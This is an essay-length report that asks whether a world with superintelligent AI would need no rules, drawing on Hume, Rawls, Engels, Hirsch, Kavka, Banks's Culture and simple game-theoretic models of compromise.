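# Would Advanced AI Remove the Need for Rules?

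## What the claim says and what rules are for

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people change the world too fast and too deeply for people to predict. The statistician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The result is usually called superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms people in nearly all intellectual work. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024), a paper on the economics of the singularity, places superintelligence a step beyond artificial general intelligence, which would match people without surpassing them by much.

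Some pictures of life after the singularity have no laws or government, even though nobody has overthrown them. The no-rules claim, as this report calls it, is that a world with superintelligence would need no governance because the problems that rules solve would be gone. If the claim is right, people who now work on institutions for advanced AI may be wasting their time, a dispute covered in a later section.

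Talk of "law and government" conflates things that can exist separately. A rule is a general standard, known in advance, for what a class of agents may, must or must not do. Governance is making, applying and enforcing rules and collective decisions, whoever does it. A state is an organisation that claims, and can maintain, a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. States govern, but so do many groups that have no territory and use no force.

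Friends choosing a place for lunch are one such group. In the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a blog post by an early writer on the dangers of AI, a reader describes the Restaurant Veto Game. One person names a restaurant. Anyone else may veto it, but only by naming another place that nobody has mentioned yet. The group eats at the first place that nobody vetoes. This is a rule in the full sense, and the friends can enforce it without a state by ignoring any veto that comes without an alternative. They need the rule because they want to eat together and like different food, not because any of them is malicious. So even a good argument that superintelligence would make the state unnecessary does not show that it would make rules unnecessary.

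### Six functions of rules

The most familiar function of rules is to restrain wrongdoing. Someone may want to steal, but the prospect of punishment makes it not worth the risk. If rules did nothing else, the no-rules claim would be fairly easy to defend, since it would require only that nobody wanted to steal or hit.

Rules also coordinate choices that are harmless on their own, such as which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Good will does not help the drivers choose, and raw intelligence doesn't help much, because the two safe outcomes are equally good and each driver's best move depends on the other's. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, so all can end up worse off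 than they need be. A rule can solve it by picking either side.

Rules also settle disputes. Two honest people can remember the same agreement differently, or agree on its wording but disagree about a case neither foresaw. They need some way to end the argument, such as a judge or a coin toss. Another function of rules is to define who owns what, a question behind many disputes. Taking a bicycle is theft only if it belongs to someone else, so rules of property have to come before rules against stealing.

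A group must also make a single decision for everybody on some questions, such as whether to dam a river. Better information narrows the disagreement but may not end it, because some people care more about the valley and others more about the electricity. A value disagreement is a difference over what is good or right that remains when the parties agree on the facts. A voting rule produces a decision without resolving the disagreement.

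The last function of rules is to limit the powerful. Constitutions, courts and terms of office constrain the people who make and enforce the other rules. These limits matter more when a ruler can do more.

### The five grounds

Five separate reasons can lead someone to the no-rules claim, and they are easy to mix up.

In the abundance version of the claim, machines produce so much that nobody has a motive to take things or fight over them. A forerunner of this idea is John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that humanity might solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years. Sharma and colleagues discuss the forecast and complain that Keynes said very little about distribution.

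One version of the claim is that superintelligent systems, or people improved by them, would have better characters and so would not want to do wrong. This resembles an older view in philosophy, ideal anarchism, which holds that a society of fully just people would need no state. But even ideal anarchism allows that such a society might have rules.

*Costless bargaining.* Much regulation deals with externalities, the harms or benefits an action has on people who did not agree to it, such as smoke from a factory. In principle, the neighbours could pay the factory's owner to stop, or the owner could pay them to put up with the smoke. In practice, such deals are hindered by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. If AI agents did all of this instantly and for free, the parties might not need a regulator.

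One argument for the claim is that machines might be able to bind themselves through credible commitments. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser cannot, or will not want to, break it later. People rely on courts partly because their word alone is weak assurance. A machine might be able to prove that it will keep its word by letting others inspect its workings. The post by Yudkowsky describes a related idea, an AI built so that its values survive a billion successive rewrites of itself. But that guarantee is meant for the AI's designers, while this argument requires one that strangers can check.

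*A single wise controller.* A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. A superintelligent singleton might make better decisions by judging every case on its merits than by following any general rule. A later section examines this idea using an Oxford lecture on the rule of law.

If each ground held completely, it would remove different functions.

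| Ground | Functions it would remove | Functions it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Restraint of theft; most rules of ownership; disputes over goods | Coordination; collective decisions; limits on power; restraint of violence that has other motives |
| Better character | Restraint of wrongdoing; limits on power, provided the powerful are good too | Coordination; ownership; honest disputes; collective decisions |
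| Costless bargaining | Most coordination; many disputes; collective decisions that side payments can settle | Ownership; restraint of anyone who takes instead of trading; limits on power |
| Self-binding machines | Outside enforcement of promises, including promises by the powerful | Ownership; collective decisions; coordination on what to promise; restraint of anyone who stays unbound |
| A single wise controller | The first five functions, since its rulings would take the place of rules | Limits on power |

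No single ground makes every function on the list unnecessary. Bargaining depends on one of them, because people can sell only what is recognisably theirs. The controller comes closest, but limits on power are meant for exactly such a ruler, one whom no rival can challenge. Sharma and colleagues review the futures sketched by the physicist Max Tegmark, and for the one with a benevolent AI dictator they record human safety as "yes" and human control as "no".

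The no-rules claim is strongest when it assumes that the AI in control has both unlimited competence and flawless character. Limits on its power would then have no mistakes or abuses to prevent. The position is coherent, but it assumes a great deal about one machine and doesn't explain how anyone would find out that the machine had such a character.

### Where the picture comes from

A famous sentence by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, appears to announce the end of rules. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented to a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, calls the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a throwing away of all the previous rules". A slightly changed magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has "all the human rules" instead. Sharma and colleagues quote the magazine wording, which does sound like a reference to statutes.

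In context, the rules in that sentence are the regularities people use for forecasting. Vinge argues that natural selection tests its solutions in the world, that people run "what if" exercises in their heads thousands of times faster, and that superhuman machines would run them faster again. Developments that people had put a million years off could then arrive within a century, and so, he concludes, "our models must be discarded". His notes for a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), describe the singularity as a place where the rules "profoundly change", which implies that rules would still exist, and after which events are harder to predict.

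Vinge is pessimistic about law. He thinks a ban on building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He is equally pessimistic about rules inside the machine's own mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because any set strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. His sentence about previous rules ends with a runaway beyond hope of control. Vinge is claiming that human rules might not hold, which is different from claiming that nobody would need them.

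*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a parable to make a similar point about whether the weak can rely on law against the strong. A city's founding laws put mice in charge of its human inhabitants and give the mice most of the property. Despite these laws, the humans would soon hold nearly all the real power.

Vinge ends by saying that he thinks some notions of ethics would apply after the singularity. He mentions what he calls Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. He also wonders about rules for telling one self from another by the bandwidth of the connection between them, in an era when minds can merge and copy parts of themselves.

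Happy worlds without laws exist only in fiction. The leading example is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its thirty trillion people live mostly on ships and in enormous artificial habitats. Machines do all the drudgery, nobody lacks anything material, and advanced AIs called Minds run the ships and many of the habitats. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that the Culture "doesn't actually have laws".

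The Culture has other ways to govern conduct. Manners cover ordinary behavior, down to how much air travel is proper over a given stretch of habitat, and people enforce them by leaving offenders off party lists and publishing sarcastic anonymous articles about them. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to prevent a second killing. Anyone may propose a referendum on anything, and everyone affected by a local question may vote on it, including machines. If a parent mistreats a child, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing after a similar small-scale vote. AIs that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and supervised exile. Banks also names one rule that the Culture follows fairly strictly: the more a person wants power, the less access to it they should have.

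By the definitions above, this is governance. Of the six functions, only defining ownership has nearly vanished, as one would expect from the argument about abundance. Banks has a separate argument for the absence of a state, which does not depend on intelligence. He argues that ships and habitats in space are nearly self-sufficient and hard to besiege without destroying them, so a central power cannot easily keep control of them.

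The Culture is weakest in its limits on power. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their passengers, but pretending does little to limit the ships' power. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, holds that all power in the Culture rests with the Minds. It cites a passage from the novel *The Player of Games* in which a citizen explains why there is so little crime: few motives remain, and it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal. So monitoring explains some of what readers may credit to abundance. The goodness of the Minds explains much of the rest, and Banks could simply stipulate that. In email interviews from 2010 that Roberts (2014) published, he described the Culture as a place people might hope to reach, not as a forecast, and doubted that they could reach it without first removing any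 genes for xenophobia.

The designer Jacque Fresco comes closest to seriously claiming that advanced AI would remove the need for rules. Yates, in a university thesis, describes Fresco's Venus Project as a social movement against "unnecessary suffering". In *Designing the Future*, Fresco argues that people need laws because goods are scarce, and calls laws "byproducts of insufficiency". If production were automated and everyone had free access to the results, he argues, theft would stop without any law against it. He would replace speed limits with automated vehicles whose sensors prevent collisions. Machines would also take over government, responding to readings from all over the planet without a committee meeting, much as a body responds to an infected toe.

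The point about theft is fair but limited, and the traffic example works against Fresco. Two automated vehicles at a junction still need a standard for which goes first. Engineers would write that standard into software, and it would still be a rule even if passengers never had to think about it. The toe analogy is also weak, because the cells of a body do not disagree about what the body is for. Fresco leaves people the task of "selecting the desired ends", which is collective decision-making, and at one point he promises only to eliminate the need for "many laws".

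None of these writers asserts the full claim, though Fresco comes close. Two others assume part of it. Banks does so in fiction, and only about laws. *Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?*, a Mises Wire article, predicts that war and debt will have destroyed the state before superintelligence arrives, and that people will develop "non-coercive solutions" in its place, so it assumes the state will be gone but leaves room for rules.

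Most of the other authors who discuss what happens after superintelligence arrives expect there will still be rules. Yudkowsky imagines a good superintelligence setting up a world that "works by better rules" and then fading into the background. Torres (2019) wants a friendly superintelligence in charge of the whole world, but on the basis of a new social contract. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts, and will in time write and enforce law themselves. Sharma and colleagues hold that even if designers give AI human values, people will still need institutions and checks on one another if they remain free to choose how they use it.

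## Philosophical argument: whether abundance makes rules pointless

The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered an earlier and more careful version of Fresco's idea that laws are a by-product of shortage. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a world in which nature gives everyone as much as they could want without any work. Nobody farms or makes clothes, and people spend their time on music and conversation. Hume thinks that kindness and friendship would flourish there, but that nobody would ever have thought of property. People would have no reason to call an object their own, because anyone who lost it could pick up another just as good.

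He supports this with cases from ordinary life. People need air and water more than anything else, yet they usually leave both in common because there is plenty for everyone. Where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people may make property of the water and leave the land open. So property seems to depend on how scarce a good is, rather than how important it is. Hume had already concluded from this in his *Treatise*, in a passage reprinted in *Justice and Property*, that a duty cannot rest on eternal truths of reason if a change of circumstances can cancel it.

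Air has become a weaker example since then, because a good can be limitless for one use and scarce for another. There is still enough air for everyone to breathe, but factories and cars can use up its capacity to carry away smoke, and governments now regulate what goes into it.

Hume also thinks that people who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would have no use for property or promises. Extreme want suspends justice too, since nobody blames a shipwrecked sailor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat. Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can produce more of them, and where people are partial to themselves but can learn to be fair.

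This is a good argument about property, but Hume did not extend it to all rules. In the next section of the same book, *Of Political Society*, he remarks that people "cannot even pass each other on the road without rules". He lists the conventions of his day: a lighter carriage gave way to a heavier one, an empty carriage to a loaded one, and traffic leaving the capital to traffic going there. More food and clothing would not have made any of these conventions unnecessary.

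His argument also requires that every individual already has more than enough, which a large total does not guarantee. Hume thought that the natural resources of his own time, if divided equally and improved by industry, would give everyone the necessities and most of the comforts of life. Yet the eighteenth century still had a great deal of property law.

### Rawls's list of conditions

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, turned Hume's argument into a list of what he called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. Some concern the setting. People share a territory, no one is strong enough to dominate the rest, and resources are moderately scarce, so cooperation is worthwhile but never yields enough to meet every demand. The others concern the people, who have different plans for their lives, make conflicting claims on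 what there is, and have imperfect knowledge and judgment. Questions of justice arise when people make such claims to a share of limited advantages. Rawls compares a world without these conflicts to one without physical danger, where nobody would have occasion to be brave.

People make conflicting claims on behalf of their religions, families and causes as well as themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Original Position*, Rawls expected people to go on disagreeing about facts, morals and religion no matter how impartial and altruistic they were. Abundance would remove disagreements about getting more goods, but not the others.

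The condition about domination matters at least as much for a world with superintelligence. Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker that they could never make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought humanity would require people to treat them gently, but justice would not apply, and the creatures would keep their possessions only by permission. If superintelligent systems were that much stronger than people, then by Hume's reasoning property rules would be useless to the machines whether goods were plentiful or not, though people would still have strong reason to want them. Many readers will reject Hume's moral conclusion and say the weak have the strongest claim to justice, but even if they are right, a party that gains nothing from a rule needs some other reason to keep it.

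Rawls allows for a society that is "in a certain sense beyond justice", where everyone can achieve their complete good or where everyone's wants fit together without coercion. He sets this case aside, but adds that even there a theory of justice would be useful for distinguishing genuine harmony from harmony that someone has forced or contrived. A superintelligence could bring about harmony by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and an observer who only counted complaints could not tell which it had done.

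### Engels and the end of the state

Rawls notes that some readers have taken Karl Marx's communism to be a society beyond justice. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels set out how the state would disappear on the way to communism.

1. While labour produces barely more than people need to survive, nearly everyone has to work nearly all the time.
2. A small class escapes from this labour and looks after society's general affairs, such as directing work, law and science.
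3. That class secures its position by force and fraud, and its leadership turns into exploitation.
4. It needs an organisation to hold down everyone else. Engels calls this organisation the state.
5. Modern industry can produce enough for everybody, so society no longer needs a separate ruling class. Private ownership of the factories now holds production back, and Engels takes the economic crises that had come about every ten years since 1825 as proof.
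6. The workers seize the state and use it to take over the factories for society as a whole. No class remains to be held down, and the state's functions fall away one after another.

The "government of persons" then gives way to the "administration of things", and the state dies out without anyone abolishing it.

Despite the slogan, Engels expected rules to remain. Society would regulate production by a definite plan, according to the needs of the community and of each individual. Somebody would have to decide whether the next factory should make pianos or hearing aids, and people who wanted the other product would have to accept the decision, which is governance as this report defines it. Hal Draper, a Marxist historian of socialism, traces the slogan to the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon and argues that Saint-Simon meant administering people as if they were things. This reading is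 harsh, but it exposes a weakness in the slogan, because most decisions about things are also decisions about the people who use them.

Even Engels's prediction about the state depends heavily on how he defines it. If a state is an instrument for holding down a class, then it ends when classes do. But an organisation could keep a monopoly on force in a classless society to deal with jealous husbands or religious feuds. To rule this out, Engels must also claim that class rule and the struggle for existence cause practically all the disorder that states suppress, and he asserts this more than he argues for it.

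He also did not think abundance was enough. In the crises he described, the warehouses were full while workers were in want, because the owners could not use the goods and machines profitably. He proposed a change of ownership, which is a change in the rules.

### What more production cannot multiply

Even if machines produced plenty and everyone had access to it, some things would still be scarce. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch examines what he calls positional goods, which people value directly or indirectly because they are scarce. He argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. The reference entry *positional economy* gives top jobs, pleasant tourist spots and front seats at the opera as examples. It also includes goods that crowding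 spoils, so a quiet beach can be positional even if none of its visitors cares about status.

Rank is the clearest example of something that abundance can't increase. In a group of a thousand people, only a hundred can be in the top tenth, however much everyone owns. Political power is similar, since doubling everyone's votes leaves everyone's influence unchanged. An exclusive club that admitted everyone would lose the exclusivity its members pay for.

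Machines can supply substitutes for some other scarce goods, but only up to a point. They might build a thousand beaches as pleasant as those of the Hamptons, the expensive resort towns near New York, but not a second copy of the village where someone's grandparents lived, or at least not one the grandchild would accept as the same place. An AI system could also give anyone its attention all day, but a famous singer has only twenty-four hours a day to divide among her fans, and a busy parent with several children has the same limit.

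Hirsch's critics mostly attack a broader claim than this argument needs. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, takes Hirsch to hold that growth consists only of rising prices for scarce positional goods, and rightly rejects this as a fallacy. But the claim that abundance makes rules pointless is doubtful if even some contested goods stay fixed in supply. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some do, but finds Hirsch too pessimistic about it. In *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, Hirsch's son writes that once a country can provide food, clothing and shelter, further growth increasingly involves goods whose value to one person depends on what others consume. On that view, abundance would shift competition towards positional goods and might intensify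 it there.

### The physical limit

Ordinary goods have a limit too, because producing them takes energy. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2×10¹³ watts, and the Sun's whole output is about 3.8×10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, which is roughly tenfold every century, the number of years *t* until it equalled the Sun's output would be

*t* = ln(3.8×10²⁶ ÷ 2×10¹³) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 30.6 ÷ 0.0227 ≈ 1,350 years.

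Faster growth would bring the date closer, to about 320 years at 10% a year and 44 years if energy use doubled every year. Using other stars would not delay it for long. Even if the galaxy had 400 billion stars as bright as the Sun, growth at 2.3% a year would use up their combined output in less than 1,200 further years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

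This is a weaker objection to abundance than it may look, and it isn't a forecast. If demand stopped growing, eight billion people could share the Sun's output and each have more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today. That might well be enough for anyone. The limit matters if wants or the population keep growing, and the population could grow very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog essay from early 2025, points out that with artificial wombs and robot nannies one person could have thousands or even millions of children. If everyone also received a basic income, somebody would have to limit how many children a person could have at public expense. Abundance would then create the need for a very intrusive rule, because cheap child-rearing removes what used to keep families small.

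### Who owns the machines

In Hume's example, the food grows wild. The abundance people expect from AI would come from factories, power stations and data centres, which somebody would control. A machine that could make unlimited bread would end hunger only for people allowed to use it, and how much it produces does not determine who they are.

Astral Codex Ten discusses an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the existing distribution of wealth permanent. AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could rise by working. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so everyone would earn the same return. If one person starts with a billion dollars and another with a thousand, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, the first is still a million times richer. Governments would also have less reason to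 share the wealth, which they do today partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly independent workers, who can then demand a vote and a share. The best case in No Set Gauge's argument is something like a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but people's importance would depend on what they or their families did before AGI.

The equal-returns argument assumes that people save at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten illustrates how unequal wealth could become if they don't. Suppose capital grows a thousandfold in a year and everyone gets a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends everything has only the next payment. The widest gap might then be between people alive early enough to invest and people born centuries later.

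Voters might also support taxes that keep the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, so that old fortunes shrink as a share of the economy. The essay considers this fairly likely. It is more doubtful that a benevolent superintelligence would make everyone equal, because companies and governments would each rather have an AI that obeys them.

Almost all of these futures include rules of ownership. Taxes and basic incomes are rules, and even the frozen distribution would need someone to recognise and defend the property rights of the rich. Companies are already writing some of the relevant rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assign any further profit to a nonprofit, and the essay criticises its plan to change this. The essay also suggests checking whether the written specifications for AI models require them, in a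 conflict, to obey their parent company or the US government. Even if two models were equally productive, a difference in that instruction could decide who rules.

Ownership might lose its meaning if a single AI planned all production and gave everyone whatever they asked for. That AI would in effect be a singleton, and limits on its power would matter more than who owned its factories.

### Whether mild scarcity needs rules

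A defender of the abundance argument can admit that some things will stay scarce and still doubt that anyone would need rules about them. People have killed for water, but rarely for luxuries such as a front seat at the opera. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which the only things left to buy are prestige goods, such as real estate on Earth or objects from before the singularity, and says that owning fewer of them than other people does not sound like a very malign form of inequality. People could also live in virtual worlds with whatever neighbours and status they chose. Outside those worlds, they could create more rankings, since a town with both a chess club and a choir has more first places than a town with only one of them.

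This reply fits well with Hume's reasoning, which allows for some scarcity as long as the loss from a theft is too small to be worth the trouble of preventing. A queue or a lottery could allocate opera seats, and disapproving looks would be enough to protect the queue. The citizens of Banks's Culture similarly enforce manners through party invitations. The reply is a good argument against using police to protect luxuries, but it does not make rules pointless, because a queue is still a rule.

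The argument that abundance makes rules pointless may also underestimate how much people care about rank. Hume complained that one person's vanity often costs more than bread for many families, so people want distinction enough to spend money on it while others go hungry. Nobody knows whether this desire would fade or grow in people who had everything else. With antiques, a society could reasonably wait to find out.

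Limits on political power or control of the machines could not safely wait. Someone who loses an antique can still eat, but whoever controls the food supply can cut off everyone else's food. Like Hume's defenceless creatures, those people would keep what they had only by the owner's permission, and they would want enforceable limits on the owner even when the owner was generous.

Mild scarcity also poorly describes some conflicts over places. Rawls observes that the ideals of saints and heroes can be as irreconcilable as any other interests, and he calls conflicts over them the most tragic of all. Two congregations that hold the same hill sacred may each have all the food and housing they want, but building one of them a better hill would not settle the dispute, because both value this particular hill.

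## Thought experiments: whether morally perfect beings would need government

The best-known statement of the idea that good people could do without a state is "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." It comes from *Federalist 51* (1788), an open letter to the people of New York written during the debate over the United States Constitution. James Madison is usually credited with the essay, although Founders Online lists the author as either Alexander Hamilton or Madison.

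Federalist No. 51 is about how to keep one branch of government from gradually taking all the power. Madison wants to give the officials of each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others, and he mentions angels to explain why such an unflattering arrangement is necessary. He writes that if men were angels, they would need no government, and that if angels governed men, nobody would need to control the government. The second claim is closer to what people hope for from a benevolent superintelligence, because it requires only the rulers to be good, while the first requires everyone to be.

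### Kavka's angels

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) argues against the first claim. He notes that the claim's supporters agree on little else. Marxists expect the state to wither away as people become less alienated, while libertarians hold that its only legitimate job is to stop people from violating one another's rights. Kavka uses "government" for what this report calls a state.

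Kavka's angels are blameless in that they try to find out what is right and then do it, but they don't know everything. They can still disagree about how far a moral principle reaches, what a moral term means or how a principle applies to a particular case. Kavka compares this with Rawls's "burdens of judgment", the ordinary reasons sensible people reach different conclusions, which a later section discusses.

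Some of these disagreements need a single answer. Suppose one angel believes that experiments on monkeys are as wrong as experiments on children, and another believes that stopping them would betray patients who will die without the results. Neither is selfish, and both have thought hard. They could agree to halve the number of experiments, but the first angel may feel that she has no right to bargain with lives that are not hers, and refusing isn't obviously a moral fault. An angel who always gave way would be like Caspar Milquetoast, a comic-strip character Kavka mentions, who cared most about avoiding quarrels.

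Kavka calls someone like the first angel an uncompromiser, someone "who will not settle a first-order dispute except on his own terms". He expects uncompromisers to take over even if nearly everyone starts out willing to settle, because they win whenever they meet a compromiser. He adapts this step from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, where cheats exploit suckers, but in his version attitudes spread by learning. Newcomers copy the angels who get results, or those angels gain control of the resources for educating newcomers. Kavka thinks newcomers can adopt the winning attitude without acting immorally, because angels can differ in attitude and still be morally perfect. Eventually uncompromisers mostly meet each other, and their disputes fester.

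A state would prevent this by threatening to punish anyone who holds out. It would also assure the angels who were willing to settle that the other side would keep its part of the bargain.

The copying is the weakest step. An angel should adopt a moral view because it seems true, and its holders' repeated wins are no evidence that it is true. Control of education is more plausible, since a child can sincerely believe whatever her teachers believe.

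### How bad open conflict has to be

A small model, with numbers chosen for this report, shows what the takeover depends on. Each side's score in a dispute measures how much of what it thinks is right gets done, and getting its way completely is worth 4. Two compromisers get 2 each. When an uncompromiser meets a compromiser, the uncompromiser gets 4 and the compromiser gets 0. Two uncompromisers get 1 each if open conflict is mild and −1 each if it is harsh.

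| One side's choice | Its result if the other side will settle | Its result if the other side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse | 4 | 1 (mild) or −1 (harsh) |

When conflict is mild, refusing to compromise gives a better result whatever the other side does. It yields 4 instead of 2 if the other side compromises, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side refuses. Those who refuse therefore spread until nobody else is left, and the average result falls from 2 to 1. Kavka calls this decline inevitable. Once everyone refuses, nobody can do better by compromising alone.

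When conflict is harsh, giving way to an uncompromiser is better than fighting him. If *p* is the share of uncompromisers in the population, the average results per dispute are

compromiser: 2(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 2 − 2*p*

uncompromiser: 4(1 − *p*) − 1*p* = 4 − 5*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 2/3. Below that share, uncompromisers do better and spread, and above it they meet each other so often that their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at two thirds uncompromisers instead of being taken over completely.

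The angels' average result is now 2/3, which is lower than when conflict was mild. Conflict has to be much worse before fear of it prevents most fights. If each side lost 18 in a fight, only a tenth of the population would be uncompromisers, and the average would recover to 1.8. Kavka's prediction that uncompromisers would take over completely therefore holds only if fighting is better than giving in. His broader claim, that angels without a state would do worse than they could, holds either way.

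The model also leaves out avoidance, which is how people usually deal with impossible neighbours. Kavka assumes that a person's strategy does not affect how many disputes he has or with whom. This assumption fits a dispute over a shared river, but not one that either side could end by moving or by dealing with someone else.

Kavka also considers avengers, angels who settle with everyone except those who have refused to settle with them before. Suppose every pair in a town has ten disputes, with the mild numbers as payoffs. Two avengers get 20 each, and two uncompromisers get 10 each. When an uncompromiser meets an avenger, the uncompromiser gets 4 the first time and 1 in each of the other nine disputes, for a total of 13, while the avenger gets 9. Either type therefore does worse than its neighbors when it is alone among the other type, though a lone avenger does only slightly worse (9 against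 10) than the uncompromisers around her, while a lone uncompromiser does much worse (13 against 20). If the town has only these two types, avengers take over when they start with more than an eighth of the population and disappear when they start with less.

Even a town full of avengers might not stay peaceful. Kavka notes that over a very long time the population could switch back and forth between the two states. For example, plain compromisers do just as well as avengers while nobody is refusing to compromise, so they can become common enough to give uncompromisers easy victims again.

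Guardians go further and ostracise anyone who breaks the rules, even when the victim was someone else. Kavka likens them to the conscientious inhabitants of John Locke's state of nature, where anyone may punish a breach of natural law. An uncompromiser could take the full 4 once from each of a hundred avengers, but from only one guardian before the others shut him out. But guardians have to know who did what and agree that it was wrong. Angels who disagree about monkeys may also disagree about whether to shun someone for refusing to bargain over them. Kavka cites a formal analysis of such sanctions by Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee, and adds that, by their own account, the result needs quite restrictive assumptions.

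### Just people who cannot see each other

Rawls had a different reason for thinking that just people would need a state, which applies even if they agree about morality. His just people are conditional cooperators, who will do their share in a fair scheme if they believe that enough others will do theirs. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, illustrate how this can fail with Virginians who would gladly pay extra for hybrid cars as long as Arizonans did too. Neither group can see what the other is buying, so neither pays extra. Rawls concluded that the state would still have to enforce rules "even when everyone is moved by the same sense of justice".

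In this argument, the threat of punishment mainly gives people information. The Virginians already want to pay, and they know they won't be paying alone because a law binds Arizonans.

### The anarchist camping trip

Brennan and Freiman reject Rawls's and Kavka's arguments and defend ideal anarchism. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who used a camping trip among friends to argue for socialism. In their version, nobody is in charge. Some of the matches, fishing rods and coffee belong to the group and some to individuals. Any camper could steal with almost no risk of punishment, but none does, and if someone is in need, someone else helps.

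Then the campers start to act like citizens of a real country. Sylvia no longer trusts the others to do their share, so she demands that somebody enforce the rules with sharp sticks. Harry and Leslie take the job and collect regular payments for it. Morgan misses some apples, sees Nina eating one and accuses her of theft on no other evidence, and the camp ostracises Nina. Before long, a Social Justice Party and an Honored Tradition Party are competing for control of the sticks. Distrust and bad behaviour have made the camp resemble a state. Brennan and Freiman claim that fully just people would live like the first camp, not that real people could.

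One could object that the first camp is less free than it looks, since everyone's safety depends on the goodwill of the others. *Domination and enforcement* contrasts Madison's view with a tradition in which freedom in society requires state enforcement, however good people are. The paper does not seem to endorse that tradition, since its subtitle calls the relation between state and freedom "contingent and non-ideal".

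A few friends in a wood are also an easy case. For large groups of strangers, Brennan and Freiman rely on dominant assurance contracts. They take Hume's example of a meadow that a thousand people would like to drain. An organiser needs $100,000 and asks each person for $100. If the total falls short, everyone who paid gets the $100 back plus $10. Someone who expects the project to fail gains $10 by paying. Someone who expects it to succeed with her help also gains, if the drained meadow is worth more than $100 to her. Paying is the better choice in both cases, so nobody has to force anyone to contribute.

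This works because the organiser needs all thousand people to pay. If two thousand people would benefit and a thousand payments were enough, a selfish neighbour could let others pay. Brennan and Freiman admit that large projects have this problem. They suggest a prize for whoever makes the last payment, and point out that just people don't want to free-ride. The second point is a fair answer to Rawls, who had assumed that people were just.

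The organiser might also run off with the money. They reply that she could build trust with small projects, and that voters face the same risk. A Virginian who won't buy a hybrid without assurance that others will too has just as little reason to study the candidates, because she can't see whether Arizonans are studying them and the winner may break his promises. If people who are just would take that risk when they vote, they would also take it when asked to contribute.

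Brennan and Freiman also think the problem might never arise, because people in a fully just society would come to know that everyone was just, much as they now know that everyone is mortal. The comparison is weak because people can see others die, but someone who keeps promises out of decency looks the same as someone who keeps them only when watched.

### Arbitration and zealots

Brennan and Freiman disagree with Kavka, arguing that morally perfect beings could settle honest disagreements through private arbitration. When a baseball player and his team disagree about a fair salary, they present their cases to a panel and accept its decision, and morally perfect beings could do the same. Brennan and Freiman add that real people, despite their flaws, already settle disputes without a state. Elinor Ostrom's field studies, which a later section covers, are the best-known evidence of this kind.

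Kavka anticipated the suggestion that angels could sign an agreement to obey a panel. If obedience is voluntary, he argues, angels who value something else more than keeping agreements will either refuse to sign or break their word when enough is at stake. If somebody forces them to obey, the panel amounts to a government.

The second half of that reply is too hasty. In the model above, any penalty larger than 2 for refusing would make settling the better choice, whoever imposed it. Each party could leave a deposit with the arbitrator and lose it by walking out, so the arbitrator wouldn't need a monopoly on force. But a deposit binds only people who choose to make one, so the angel who objects to monkey experiments could decline and keep blocking the laboratory door.

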